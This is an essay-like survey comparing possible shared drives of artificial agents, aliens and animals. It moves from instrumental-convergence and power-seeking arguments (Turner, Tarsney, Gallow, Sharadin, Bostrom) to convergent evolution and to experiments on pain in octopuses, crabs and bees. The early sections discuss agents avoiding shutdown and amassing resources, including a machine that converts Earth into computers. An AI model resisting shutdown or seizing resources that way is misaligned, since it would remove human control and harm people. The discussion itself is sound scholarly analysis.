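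Finally, she favours choices that leave her more choices later. If she is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one, she will probably wait on the first day, since that day's prize is unlikely to be her favourite.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, and concludes that the thesis is "mostly false". Even the bias towards later choices can work against survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. All else being equal, she will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices later.

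The roulette case shows that keeping options open and staying alive are different goals, but it is unusual in that the agent must risk death to get further choices. An animal that avoids a cliff edge usually preserves both its life and its options. So Gallow's result counts against deriving a wish to survive from rationality alone, but it doesn't show that such a wish would be rare among agents in ordinary surroundings.

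### Counting possible rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the bias towards keeping options open a more general mathematical form. The paper models an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Each state gives it a reward, and later rewards may count for less than earlier ones. The agent follows the policy that brings the greatest total.

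In their main example, the agent can first go left, go right or shut down permanently. The room on the right has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move back and forth. The room on the left also has two, but the agent can stay in only one. So everything it could do on the left has a counterpart on the right, but not the reverse.

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well the agent could do from there on average, across the different rewards it might have. In symbols, power is ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]. Here V*(s) is the best total the agent can get starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s already, E is the average over possible rewards, and γ is the discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out what the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit. If rewards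 are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and a state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3. (This 2/3 is an average reward, the expected value of the better of two random numbers. It only happens to match the probability in the two-door example.)

The theorems are about what holds for "most" rewards. We take any assignment of rewards to states, or any set of beliefs about them, and shuffle the rewards among the states. Thorstad describes the two main results. The first is that if one state's options include a relabelled copy of another's, at least as many shuffles give the first state more power than the second as give it less. The second applies when two actions lead into regions that the agent can't reach any other way. If one region contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger region is optimal under at least as many shuffles as the other action.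 So under most shuffles, going right is at least as good as going left, and either is at least as good as shutting down.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown and don't establish this further claim. "Power" in the model means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent would seek power in this sense whether it wanted to save whales or drink green tea.

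Thorstad also replaces the example's shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep. The agent can move between any of these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of both rooms, so by the same theorem most agents should want to go in and stay there. The natural reply is that a sensible agent wouldn't care how many sheep-counting states there were, because they are all much alike. But then the number of states behind a door doesn't reliably predict what an agent will choose, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

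Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it actually has. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling this person's values among the four outcomes would favour a crime, but that doesn't make a crime likely, because the person's values were shaped by upbringing and character rather than assigned at random.

This objection also applies to aliens, whose desires would have a history too. Bostrom thinks it wouldn't be very surprising if an evolved alien cared about food, temperature, injury or its offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. If aliens share such concerns with us, natural selection would explain why, and a random draw of desires would be a bad model of their desires. The theorem of Turner and colleagues is most useful when we know least about how an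 agent acquired its desires.

### When power can't rank an agent's options

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of convergence that makes weaker assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings. The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. At each point it has a menu of lotteries, which are the sets of probabilities over outcomes that its possible plans would produce. Its goals are random in that we favour no outcome in advance, rule out no pattern of preferences, and assume only that it isn't indifferent to everything.

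Suppose one path offers an agent every lottery that another path offers, plus at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random preferences is then more likely to take the first path than the second, because the larger set can't leave it worse off and, for some preferences, leaves it better off. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent could improve on any lottery in the smaller set, it will choose the larger set with probability 1. It would even accept a small enough risk to get the larger set.

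Survival roughly fits this pattern. A surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, and it has other options too. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney considers the case for resources weaker, because it assumes that money or energy would help achieve any end.

Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither option's set of possibilities contains the other's. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that ranks every pair of situations can predict what random agents will tend to do. The proof works for three or more outcomes. With three, the agent chooses between two abilities. A veto lets it rule out one outcome, after which the other two are equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. In the table, a good outcome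 is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

| Agent | Expected utility with a veto | Expected utility with a boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: two good outcomes, one bad | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please: one good outcome, two bad | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one thing it dislikes, while the other wants a better chance of getting the one thing it likes. Neither ability is more powerful overall. We would likewise need to know something about an alien species' values to guess whether it would rather have a shield or a faster ship.

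Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would want such power, unless getting it required sacrificing too much or the agent was already content with its prospects. Among many agents of comparable strength, seeking power is very risky and often rules out things an agent may value, such as a quiet private life. Bostrom also acknowledges that powerful rivals complicate the reasons to expand. So the thesis would be more useful for predicting the behaviour of a species with no equals nearby than of one with many.

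### Enough resources, or as many as possible

Claims that all rational agents share some reasons are older than the debate about machines. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin describes several from moral philosophy. On a common reading, Immanuel Kant argued that beings with limited powers will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, and so have reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls built a theory of justice partly on "primary goods", which a rational and reasonable person would want whatever else they valued. Kant and Rawls drew hopeful conclusions from this kind of reasoning, but Bostrom uses it to argue that a superintelligent machine might be dangerous.

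Sharadin's main question is what it means for an action to promote a goal. If this means making success more likely, we have to say what we are comparing the action with. Comparing it with doing nothing doesn't always work. Suppose a job applicant will get the post only by doing nothing. Doing nothing then promotes the applicant's goal, although it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin therefore treats every such claim as a comparison between two specified actions.

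This makes instrumental reasons less alarming. Almost whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. We needn't fear Brett unless he is likely to face only those two options. Similarly, almost any agent has a reason to acquire an extreme amount of resources rather than none, but it doesn't follow that the agent has a reason to prefer an extreme amount to a moderate one. A person who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

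Bostrom anticipates part of this objection. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep using resources after making them, to check repeatedly that there were 32. It would do so only if it had no better use for its effort and gave up nothing that mattered to get the extra resources. Bostrom expects that an advanced civilisation would have to give up very little, because it could launch a single self-copying probe that would build others as it spread.

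Sharadin replies that many goals, such as buying gum, aren't open-ended the way calculating ever more digits of pi is, and that nobody has shown that most goals are. Even for an open-ended goal, an agent may be better off pursuing a moderate amount of resources, since acquiring an extreme amount is harder and can fail in worse ways. Self-copying probes that were easy to build would weaken this last reply, but an agent that only wanted to buy gum would still have no use for the extra resources.

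We need only the modest version of convergence to reason about the radio telescope builders. We know they build radio telescopes, so we needn't treat their desires as random. They need metal and electrical power, but that doesn't mean they want as much of either as they can get.

### What the shared drives would amount to

If the argument is sound, we could expect many unknown agents to protect their existence, resist changes to their goals, value information, and seek usable matter and energy. This would help us predict their behavior but give us little reason to think their inner lives resemble ours. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower may or may not overcome. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally call that a drive. An alien might likewise avoid danger without feeling fear, because it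 has to stay alive to carry out its plans.

Wanting the same things can also set agents against each other, even without hostility. Two species that both need a rare metal understand each other's interest in a mine, and may fight over it for that reason. Turner and colleagues recall that Minsky once imagined a machine that was given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and turned the whole planet and everyone on it into computing hardware. The machine had nothing against people, but they were made of material it could use.

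Rivalry isn't inevitable, however. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each has complete power over the order, and the others' power doesn't reduce it. But if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others couldn't prevent it.

Gallow adds that an agent which likes having choices might lose some by getting rid of everyone else, since other agents tend to create new decisions. That could give it a reason to keep them around, but Bostrom warns against relying on such instrumental reasons. An agent that cooperates only because doing so serves its goal would stop as soon as it expected to do better another way.

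## Shared drives from natural selection

Gallow's imaginary agent gets her desires at random, but a living creature inherits many of its desires from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. This should make some desires far more common than others. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum (2021) applies this reasoning to aliens, arguing that complex life on any planet must have evolved by natural selection. Evolving creatures repeatedly face the same problems, such as finding energy and escaping predators, and Kershenbaum thinks these problems have few good solutions. If so, aliens should share many solutions, and perhaps some wants, with animals on Earth.

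### Why aliens would have evolved

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ in heritable traits that affect how many offspring they leave. It doesn't require DNA, carbon or a planet like Earth.

Kershenbaum thinks natural selection is universal because nothing else we know of can build complicated organisms out of simple ones. An eye has many parts that work together, and the chance that they would all arise at once is negligible. They have to accumulate through small changes, with the useful ones persisting and the harmful ones dying out. In Nautilus' *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021), Kershenbaum concedes that it is uncomfortable to believe something because nobody can think of an alternative. But even if there were a second mechanism, selection would probably still operate on most planets with life, since its conditions are easy to meet.

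Natural selection makes some popular fictional aliens implausible. In Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*, a huge cloud of gas in space is far more intelligent than people. Kershenbaum asks what the less intelligent clouds before it were like, and what they gained by becoming cleverer. The ocean in Lem's *Solaris* has a similar problem, because a single being that covers a planet has no rivals to outbreed.

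Even where selection operates, it lets us predict behaviour only in broad terms. Kershenbaum points out that a biologist can't say which seed a chicken will peck next, but can say that it will look for seeds. An alien animal will likewise look for energy, though we can't say in what form. In Live Science's *What Darwin Can Tell Us About Aliens*, the zoologist Samuel Levin says living things appear to be "trying to do things". A drive in this sense is just a dependable tendency to seek or avoid something.

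### Common problems and few solutions

All living things use energy and have to get more. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson (2021) quotes in *A Zoologist’s Guide to Our Past*, Kershenbaum imagines early life everywhere drawing energy from non-living sources until some organisms begin to eat others. Prey that avoid being eaten then leave more offspring, and movement, social life and communication come later.

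We need to assume very little about an alien to expect it to seek energy and safety. We have to assume more to expect other drives. An urge to find a mate is useful only if reproduction takes two individuals, and Kershenbaum is "a bit stumped" about how aliens would reproduce. The form that rivalry takes depends on how food and other resources are distributed. According to the sociobiology that Freitas summarises, animals tend to defend territories when resources are uniform across an area, and to form dominance hierarchies when resources come in clumps that a few individuals can monopolise. An alien species might therefore compete fiercely without caring about rank.

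Kershenbaum's main example of a problem with few solutions is flight. An animal can jump, float or use a wing, and has few other options. On Earth, birds, bats, pterosaurs and insects evolved flight separately, and all use wings. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien*, Kershenbaum argues that the differences between bats and bees strengthen the case that flight has few solutions. A bee is too small to fly by flapping as a bat does, so it must also generate lift on the backward stroke, but its wing is still a membrane on a stiff frame. Other features are accidents of history. We have four limbs because a four-finned fish came ashore almost 400 million years ago, and that fish could easily have had six fins.

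Behaviour can converge as well. Kershenbaum, who studies both wolves and dolphins, once slowed down a dolphin's whistle and found that it sounded rather like a howl. Both animals call over long distances through surroundings that distort and absorb sound, and varying the pitch helps preserve the message.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris makes much bolder claims. The University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET* reports his view that limbs, brains and intelligence are "almost guaranteed" on any Earth-like planet. He argues that only a tiny fraction of the astronomical number of conceivable organisms would work, so separate lineages keep evolving the same forms. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved similar camera eyes independently. Conway Morris also counts disgust as convergent, because leaf-cutter ants, like people, avoid sources of infection. This is reasonable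 evidence that ants and people share a drive to avoid infection, but it doesn't show that ants feel disgust.

He reckons there should be a great many intelligent species even if only one attempt in a hundred produced something like a human, so he finds it very strange that we have met none. The silence could equally be a reason to doubt that human-like intelligence is so likely. Kershenbaum points out that dolphins are extremely intelligent but have no hands and no need for technology. A planet whose only intelligent animals were like dolphins would never send a signal.

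### Relatives, hunters and partners

Kershenbaum expects animals anywhere to cooperate when both sides benefit. But much of the cooperation on Earth is between relatives, and this depends on how inheritance works. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a tendency to help a relative can spread if

rb > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number the relative gains. The relatedness r is roughly the chance that the relative has inherited the same copy of a given gene. For human full siblings r is 1/2, so the relative must gain more than twice as many offspring as the helper loses. For members of a clone r is 1, so the relative only has to gain more than the helper loses. For strangers r is close to 0.

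Kershenbaum accepts that family cooperation is less certain to evolve among aliens than wings are. We don't know what aliens have in place of genes, so their family relationships and social life may be quite different from ours. Even a species with genes like ours would gain little from family loyalty if its young drifted off and mixed in the open sea, because its neighbours would rarely be kin.

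In Air & Space Magazine's *The Science of Aliens, Part I*, the astrobiologist Dirk Schulze-Makuch expects intelligent aliens to have predatory roots, because hunting rewards intelligence. He argues that a lion has to be smarter than an antelope, and that a wolf has to be smarter than a mountain lion because it is weaker and must anticipate its prey and communicate with the pack. He therefore thinks that aliens, like humans, would probably still have some aggressive traits. But elephants and gorillas live on plants and are among the most intelligent mammals, so hunting can't be the only route to intelligence. Plant eaters also face hard problems, such as remembering where and when scattered trees bear fruit.

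António and Schulze-Makuch (2010), in *The power of social structure*, put more weight on how members of a species live together. Their example is *Ardipithecus ramidus*, an early member of the human lineage that lived more than four million years ago. They infer from its anatomy that females chose their mates, rather than males competing through aggression and intimidation as chimpanzees and gorillas do. They suggest that female choice made groups calmer and more stable, which encouraged exploration and new techniques, and eventually technology.

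Social life is difficult to reconstruct from bones, and this is only one lineage. Chimpanzees also use tools despite their aggression. Still, if Döbler and Carbon are right that detectable technology points to some social life, telescope builders must at least tolerate one another, which requires some restraint. We can't infer from this whether they would be fond of one another.

### Crows, apes and octopuses

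If intelligence is a good solution to common problems, it should have evolved more than once. Crows and apes are a good test. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a small lizard-like creature that lived over 300 million years ago, according to Quanta Magazine, and most of its descendants are not known to be good planners.

In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues tested self-control in ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows, all members of the crow family. Each bird first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then switched to a transparent tube, so the bird could see the food and had to resist pecking at it through the side. The three species did about as well as great apes had in an earlier study, though the birds' brains are far smaller.

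In 2020, Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight hand-raised ravens tests adapted from a set designed for primates. For example, the ravens had to choose the larger of two amounts of food or use a person's gestures to find hidden food. By four months old, they scored much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans on social tasks and tasks about quantities and causes. They were weaker on spatial tasks, such as tracking food under cups that changed places.

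Biologists disagree about what to conclude from results like these. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* suggests that only a few kinds of nervous system may be able to produce flexible behaviour, in which case similar behaviour is a fair sign of similar thinking. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises the widespread assumption that distant species have converged on the same general intelligence and differ only in how much of it they have. Equal scores can mislead, because a bird might pass the tube test through self-control or because it has already learned about transparent surfaces. The experiments are better evidence that crows and apes can solve the same problems than that they solve them in the same way.

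Octopuses extend the comparison to animals more distantly related to us. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* cites evidence that central nervous systems evolved separately in chordates, which include vertebrates, and in protostomes, which include octopuses and insects. Octopuses are mostly solitary, and many live for only a year or two. The title of one study states its main finding: *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*. So an animal can become a good problem-solver without a rich social life, and we shouldn't infer social feelings from cleverness alone. Octopuses are a less useful model for a species that builds telescopes, because they usually die too soon to teach their young anything.

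### One family tree

All this evidence comes from a single tree of life. *On the Limits of Diversity* (Klimentidis, 2012), a review of a book on convergence, notes that Earth has a finite number of ecological niches and that the organisms filling them share a common origin. For example, wings evolved four times, but always in animals that already had muscles and nerves.

Even octopus and human intelligence did not evolve completely independently. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, report that at least 30 neuropeptide systems go back to the common ancestor of protostomes, which include octopuses, and deuterostomes, which include humans. Neuropeptides are small signalling molecules that can spread beyond the cell that released them and change how a whole network of nerve cells responds, sometimes for minutes or longer. They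 affect motivation and attention, so sharing them could help make two animals' drives alike. The voltage-gated ion channels that nerve cells use for electrical signals existed before there were animals.

Kershenbaum replies that the common ancestor of humans and octopuses was "a little slime ball" whose descendants include almost every animal alive. Few of them are intelligent, so the octopus can't have got its intelligence just by inheriting it from that ancestor. This is right, but the ancestor may still have supplied something that is necessary for intelligence but not enough to produce it. We can't learn from life on Earth how often intelligence evolves in creatures that start with different signals and different cells.

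This objection weakens the case for shared drives for energy and safety much less, because that case doesn't depend on counting separate origins. A creature that does nothing about running out of energy will leave fewer descendants, whatever it is made of. The shared chemistry also doesn't prove that octopuses are like us in other ways. Sinmez and colleagues warn that common molecules show common ancestry but don't, by themselves, show similar thought or experience.

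### Replaying the tape

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould doubted that evolution would repeat itself even on Earth. *Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology* traces the argument to the Burgess Shale, a deposit of fossil sea animals from the Cambrian period, many with body plans unlike anything alive today. Only a few of the body plans found there survived. Gould argued that if others had survived instead, later animals would have looked very different, and that if we replayed the tape of life, nothing like humans would be likely to appear. As *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* explains, he meant both that unpredictable events change the course of evolution and that some steps are possible only after certain earlier ones.

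A long experiment with bacteria supports both sides. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from almost identical cells and kept them on a small daily ration of glucose. All twelve evolved to grow faster on it. Their flasks also contained citrate, which this species normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Only one population evolved the ability to do so, after more than 30,000 generations. Lenski's colleague Zachary Blount then restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population. The ability evolved again, but only in descendants of samples from generation 20,000 or later, so it seems to have depended on earlier mutations.

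*Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reviews other evidence that evolution is repeatable. Similar traits have often evolved in different species through separate mutations in the same genes. But this can happen only in species that have those genes, so it is weak evidence about aliens. Kershenbaum takes the middle position that a replay of evolution would differ in many ways, but features constrained by physics or the logic of selection would return.

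Hanson accepts much of this but objects that it describes the aliens' past. He expects humans to meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, and thinks deliberate design will by then have long replaced natural selection as the main influence on them. He is fairly willing to believe that they once had predators, societies and language, but finds it absurd to conclude, as Kershenbaum does, that they will still have families, pets and books.

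In his book, Kershenbaum answers that even designed beings would have to compete, so game theory would still apply to them. In reply to Hanson's criticism, he said that as a zoologist he had given such beings only one chapter. Competition would probably preserve an interest in resources and self-protection, but it is less clear why it would preserve parental love in beings that no longer raised children. Perhaps they would keep that love on purpose, since agents usually have an instrumental reason to preserve what they already value.

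### Different ways of life

Species can evolve similar abilities without evolving similar motives. Chimpanzees and bonobos are close relatives and similarly intelligent, but male chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups, while neighbouring bonobo groups often mix peacefully. An alien with ape-like intelligence therefore needn't have the motives of either.

The biologist E. O. Wilson, an expert on ants, imagined a more extreme case, which Freitas quotes. The anthropologist George Murdock had listed 67 customs that human cultures share, and Wilson wrote a matching list for a society of insect-like aliens more intelligent than people. Wilson's list includes 31 of Murdock's items, among them education, ethics, law, medicine, trade and hospitality. It omits marriage, personal names, property rights, joking and funeral rites, and adds caste laws, cannibalism, sterile workers, mutual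 regurgitation and "queen obeisance".

Because Wilson invented this society, the overlap isn't evidence of how common such aliens are. Schulze-Makuch doubts that such a society would do well, since much of what social insects do is genetically programmed and they adapt poorly to change. But Wilson stipulates that his aliens are flexible, and sterility doesn't obviously prevent workers from learning. The aliens would still need food, shelter and protection from disease. They would also have an ethics, though presumably one that humans would find hard to accept.

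Parental love might be rare among aliens. Freitas links it to having a few helpless young that the parents teach. In an ant-like colony, the workers have no young, and the queen has far too many to know individually. Nurses would need a strong drive to look after larvae, but it could be directed at whichever larva was hungry.

Fairness depends on partners being able to refuse to cooperate. An animal that resents a poor share and finds another partner may get a better share next time. A sterile worker in a colony can't do this, because her genes reach the next generation only through her relatives there. Holding out for more food would mostly harm her own chances of passing on those genes.

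Grief seems to depend on attachment to particular individuals. The psychologist John Archer has argued that it is a drawback of such attachment, because the same bond that makes an animal search for a missing companion also causes distress when the companion can't come back. Ants remove their dead, which keeps the nest clean, without needing such attachment. Wilson and colleagues found in the 1950s that ants carry a dead nestmate to the refuse pile because of chemicals such as oleic acid, which build up as the body decays. When the researchers dabbed oleic acid on live ants, other workers carried them off too, despite their struggling, and kept doing so until the ants had cleaned themselves.

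Every way of life requires energy and safety, at least for a time. But selection doesn't always favour safety. Female octopuses often starve to death while guarding their eggs, and a drive that kills the mother can still spread if enough of her young survive. So we can expect an evolved alien to seek energy and usually to avoid damage, even if it has no plans that its death would interrupt. Before expecting it to love its children, resent a bad bargain or mourn, we would need to know how it raises its young, whether it can choose its partners, and whether it can tell one companion from another.

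## Avoiding discomfort: pain evidence from animals distant from us

An alien shaped by selection will usually avoid damage. Many people would go further and say that it avoids discomfort, which includes three separate claims: that the alien detects damage, that it weighs damage against its other needs, and that damage feels bad to it.

Nociception, the detection of damage, is very common. In *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish* (2022), Kuo, Sneddon and colleagues attribute it to all animals, since an animal has to notice harm to survive. *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, a review of research on crustaceans, attributes specialised damage receptors to most animals. The reflex these receptors trigger doesn't require a brain. In 2013, Hague and colleagues found that severed octopus arms still pulled away from forceps, acetic acid and fresh water, but not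 from a gentle touch or seawater.

In people too, detecting harm and feeling pain can occur separately. A hand pulls back from a hot pan before the pain starts. *Designing Brains for Pain* (Key and Brown, 2018) mentions lobotomy patients who said they were in pain but that it wasn't unpleasant. Key and Brown don't count this as pain, because they define pain as an unpleasant feeling. That is also the sense that matters here, since the question is whether an alien's injuries are bad for it.

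### Getting beyond reflexes

Researchers test whether an animal does more than react by looking for behaviour that a simple reflex couldn't produce. In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* (2026), Schnell, Browning and colleagues apply eight criteria to octopuses, cuttlefish, squid and nautiluses. Four are about behaviour and four are about the nervous system, including whether damage signals reach brain regions that combine information from several senses.

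One behavioural test is whether the animal makes trade-offs. A reflex should be the same whether an animal is hungry or full, so if an animal accepts more harm for better food, something inside it must be comparing the two. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) describes an experiment in which thirsty rats had to cross a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. The rats drank gradually more as the tunnel got warmer or the drink got sweeter, and the pattern was smooth enough for the researchers to predict how much a rat would drink at an untested combination. The physiologist Michel Cabanac concluded that pleasure and displeasure work as a common currency that lets an animal compare things as different as cold and sugar.

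Researchers also check whether an animal protects the injured part of its body, which suggests it registers where the injury is. Another test is whether it learns to avoid harm. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* describes fruit flies that still avoided a smell 24 hours after researchers paired it with electric shocks. But people can form simple associations without being aware of them, so Schnell and colleagues give more weight to harder kinds of learning. One of these is linking a cue to a harm that follows only after a pause, which fruit flies can also do.

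The last test is whether an injured animal seeks pain relief. If it learns to go where it can get a painkiller, but only when injured, it presumably wants its present state to end. A local anaesthetic blocks signals in the injured limb, so a preference for it shows at least that the animal wants those signals to stop. A preference for a drug that acts in the brain would be better evidence that the animal wants a feeling to stop.

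A lasting change in behaviour after injury is weaker evidence of pain than it may seem. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* (Mather, 2022) describes injured squid that noticed an approaching fish from further away and fled sooner. When researchers gave injured squid an anaesthetic, the squid lost this wariness and the fish caught more of them. The wariness therefore helps them survive, but it may not require a decision. The squid never tended their wounds, although they could reach nearby parts of their bodies, and nerve cells on the uninjured side also became more sensitive. Schnell and colleagues point out that injury might simply make a squid more sensitive all over.

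### Acid, lidocaine and a missing group

In 2021, the biologist Robyn Crook published the best-known experiment on pain in octopuses. Crook first tested which of two patterned chambers each pygmy octopus preferred, then injected some of them with dilute acetic acid in one arm and put them in their preferred chamber for 20 minutes. They later avoided that chamber, while octopuses injected with only saline didn't change their preference. The octopuses given acid also groomed the injection site with their beaks and stripped off some skin, which octopuses don't do after a pinch or a cut. Schnell and colleagues suggest that this behavior might help release venom after a sting.

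Crook then tested pain relief with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Each octopus received one injection before entering its preferred chamber and another before entering the other chamber. Each group had seven or eight animals.

| Before the preferred chamber | Before the other chamber | Later choice |
|---|---|---|
| Acid | Lidocaine | Shifted to the lidocaine chamber |
| Saline | Lidocaine | No change |
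| Acid | Saline | Not tested |

The second row shows that octopuses don't like lidocaine for its own sake. But Schnell and colleagues point out that the experiment needed the group in the third row. An octopus that had learned to avoid the acid chamber would move to the other one even if the lidocaine gave it no relief. The effect of the acid might also have been wearing off on its own. So the experiment is good evidence that octopuses avoid a place where they were in a bad state, but weaker evidence that they value relief.

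Crook also recorded from the nerves that connect the arms to the brain, after removing the brain. The acid set off more than 30 minutes of activity, which lidocaine quickly stopped. In an October 2026 review, Sinmez and colleagues point out that the recordings show a lasting signal of damage but can't show how a brain would interpret it.

Relief tests can give confusing results even in farm animals. Sinmez and colleagues describe an experiment on calves whose horn buds had been removed under local anaesthetic. The calves preferred a pen where they had also received the painkiller meloxicam to one where they had received only the anaesthetic. But they avoided a pen where they had received a different painkiller, ketoprofen. The researchers suggested, but didn't test, that the ketoprofen had worn off while the calves were still in the pen, so that they associated the pen with growing pain.

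Kuo and colleagues measured how long young cuttlefish spent grooming an injection site by touching it with their other arms. They filmed five or six animals per group for ten minutes each. Cuttlefish that were anaesthetised but not injected never groomed, and those injected with seawater or lidocaine alone groomed very little. A 0.5% acid solution produced more grooming, and a 2% solution produced more still. Every animal injected with both lidocaine and acid groomed less than any animal given the same dose of acid alone.

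Kuo and colleagues conclude that a cuttlefish that tends a wound is aware of the damage. The experiment shows that grooming depends on signals from the injured spot and increases with the size of the injury. But lidocaine stops those signals before they leave the arm, so it would reduce grooming whether or not the cuttlefish felt anything.

A drug can also fail to reduce an animal's reactions to injury even if the animal is in pain. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, injected acid into one leg of each crab. The crabs rubbed the leg and held it off the floor, and some shed it. Morphine changed the crabs' behaviour in other ways but didn't reduce their reactions to the acid. This might mean either that the crabs weren't in pain or that morphine doesn't relieve pain in crabs.

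### Crabs and bees with something to lose

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes an experiment in which researchers gave crabs gradually stronger shocks inside their shells. The kind of shell didn't affect the voltage at which crabs first flinched, but crabs in less desirable shells moved out at lower voltages. This suggests that crabs flinch by reflex but decide whether to move out. They are also less likely to leave if they can smell a predator.

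*Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light* (Barr and Elwood, 2024) reports a similar test, run in 2008, on 60 shore crabs. These crabs normally hide from gulls under rocks during the day. Each crab started in an area with either dim light (180 lux) or bright light (2,060 lux) and could escape into a dark shelter. Entering the shelter brought no shock, a 6-volt shock or a 12-volt shock. Ten crabs were tested under each of the six combinations of light and shock, and each crab had 20 two-minute trials.

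In the first trial, 57 of the 60 crabs went into the shelter. Crabs that got a shock usually ran out at once, however bright it was outside. But in the last five trials, crabs entered less often if the shock was stronger and more often if the light was brighter.

In dim light, even crabs that had never had a shock began to use the shelter less. Barr and Elwood suspect that lifting them out after each trial discouraged them. Over the whole experiment, crabs in dim light entered less often at every voltage, and the voltage made more difference in bright light. We might have expected it to make more difference in dim light, where a crab risks less by staying outside. So a fixed reflex can't explain what the crabs did, but it isn't clear how they combined the dangers of shock and light.

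In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) tested 41 bumblebees, one at a time, in an arena with four feeders. Two feeders of one colour always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two, of a second colour, held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the bee's group. After each bee had fed with all four feeders at room temperature, the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C. When all four feeders were equally sweet, the heated pair's share of feeding fell from 50% to 30%. But the less sugar the unheated feeders held, the more often the bees fed at the heated ones.

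The bees seemed to choose from memory. On their first trip they landed on a feeder without feeding an average of 2.45 times, but on their last trip only 1.09 times. This suggests they had learned what to expect from a feeder's colour or position and no longer needed to try each one. In a follow-up with only ten bees, the researchers removed the heat and replaced the sugar solution with water, and the bees went on choosing much as before. A reflex in the legs couldn't produce these choices, because the bees made them before they felt any heat.

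In a 2026 critique, Read and Nityananda argued that a trade-off like this might still be very simple. A microbe could be hard-wired to swim towards sugar and away from heat, with a fixed strength for each. With more flexible weighing, the effect of heat would depend on how good the alternative is (a statistical interaction). When they reanalysed the data with a simpler statistical model, they found no reliable interaction of the right kind.

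Gibbons, Versace and colleagues reply in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees* that the simpler model assumes all bees react to heat in the same way, when they varied widely. In their model, the interaction has a P value of 0.033, which corrects the 0.039 in the original paper. The value is 0.037 if they include nine bees excluded for not showing the expected preference when nothing was heated. Their statistical argument is stronger because their model fits the data much better. But these values are fairly close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, and they come from one experiment. The evidence that bees accept some heat for better food is stronger than the evidence that they weigh the two flexibly.

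### Does any of it hurt?

Sinmez and colleagues distinguish an observable response, an internal state, a valuation and a conscious feeling. The shore crab's sudden run is a response. Their example of an internal state comes from young zebrafish, which swam more and reacted more to faint movements for several minutes after spending 30 seconds in flowing water. This doesn't tell us whether the fish had liked the current. The bees' and hermit crabs' choices and the octopuses' avoidance of the acid chamber are evidence of valuation. None of the experiments detects feeling directly, so the dispute is about whether we can infer it from the other three.

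Those who think we can infer pain rely on the variety of the evidence. Schnell and colleagues have high or very high confidence that octopuses meet six of the eight criteria. They have only medium confidence about the other two, trade-offs and relief-seeking, because nobody has tested either in cephalopods with the right controls. They aren't confident that any group of cephalopods fails any criterion. Each result can be explained without pain, but the explanations differ from test to test, whereas pain would explain all the results.

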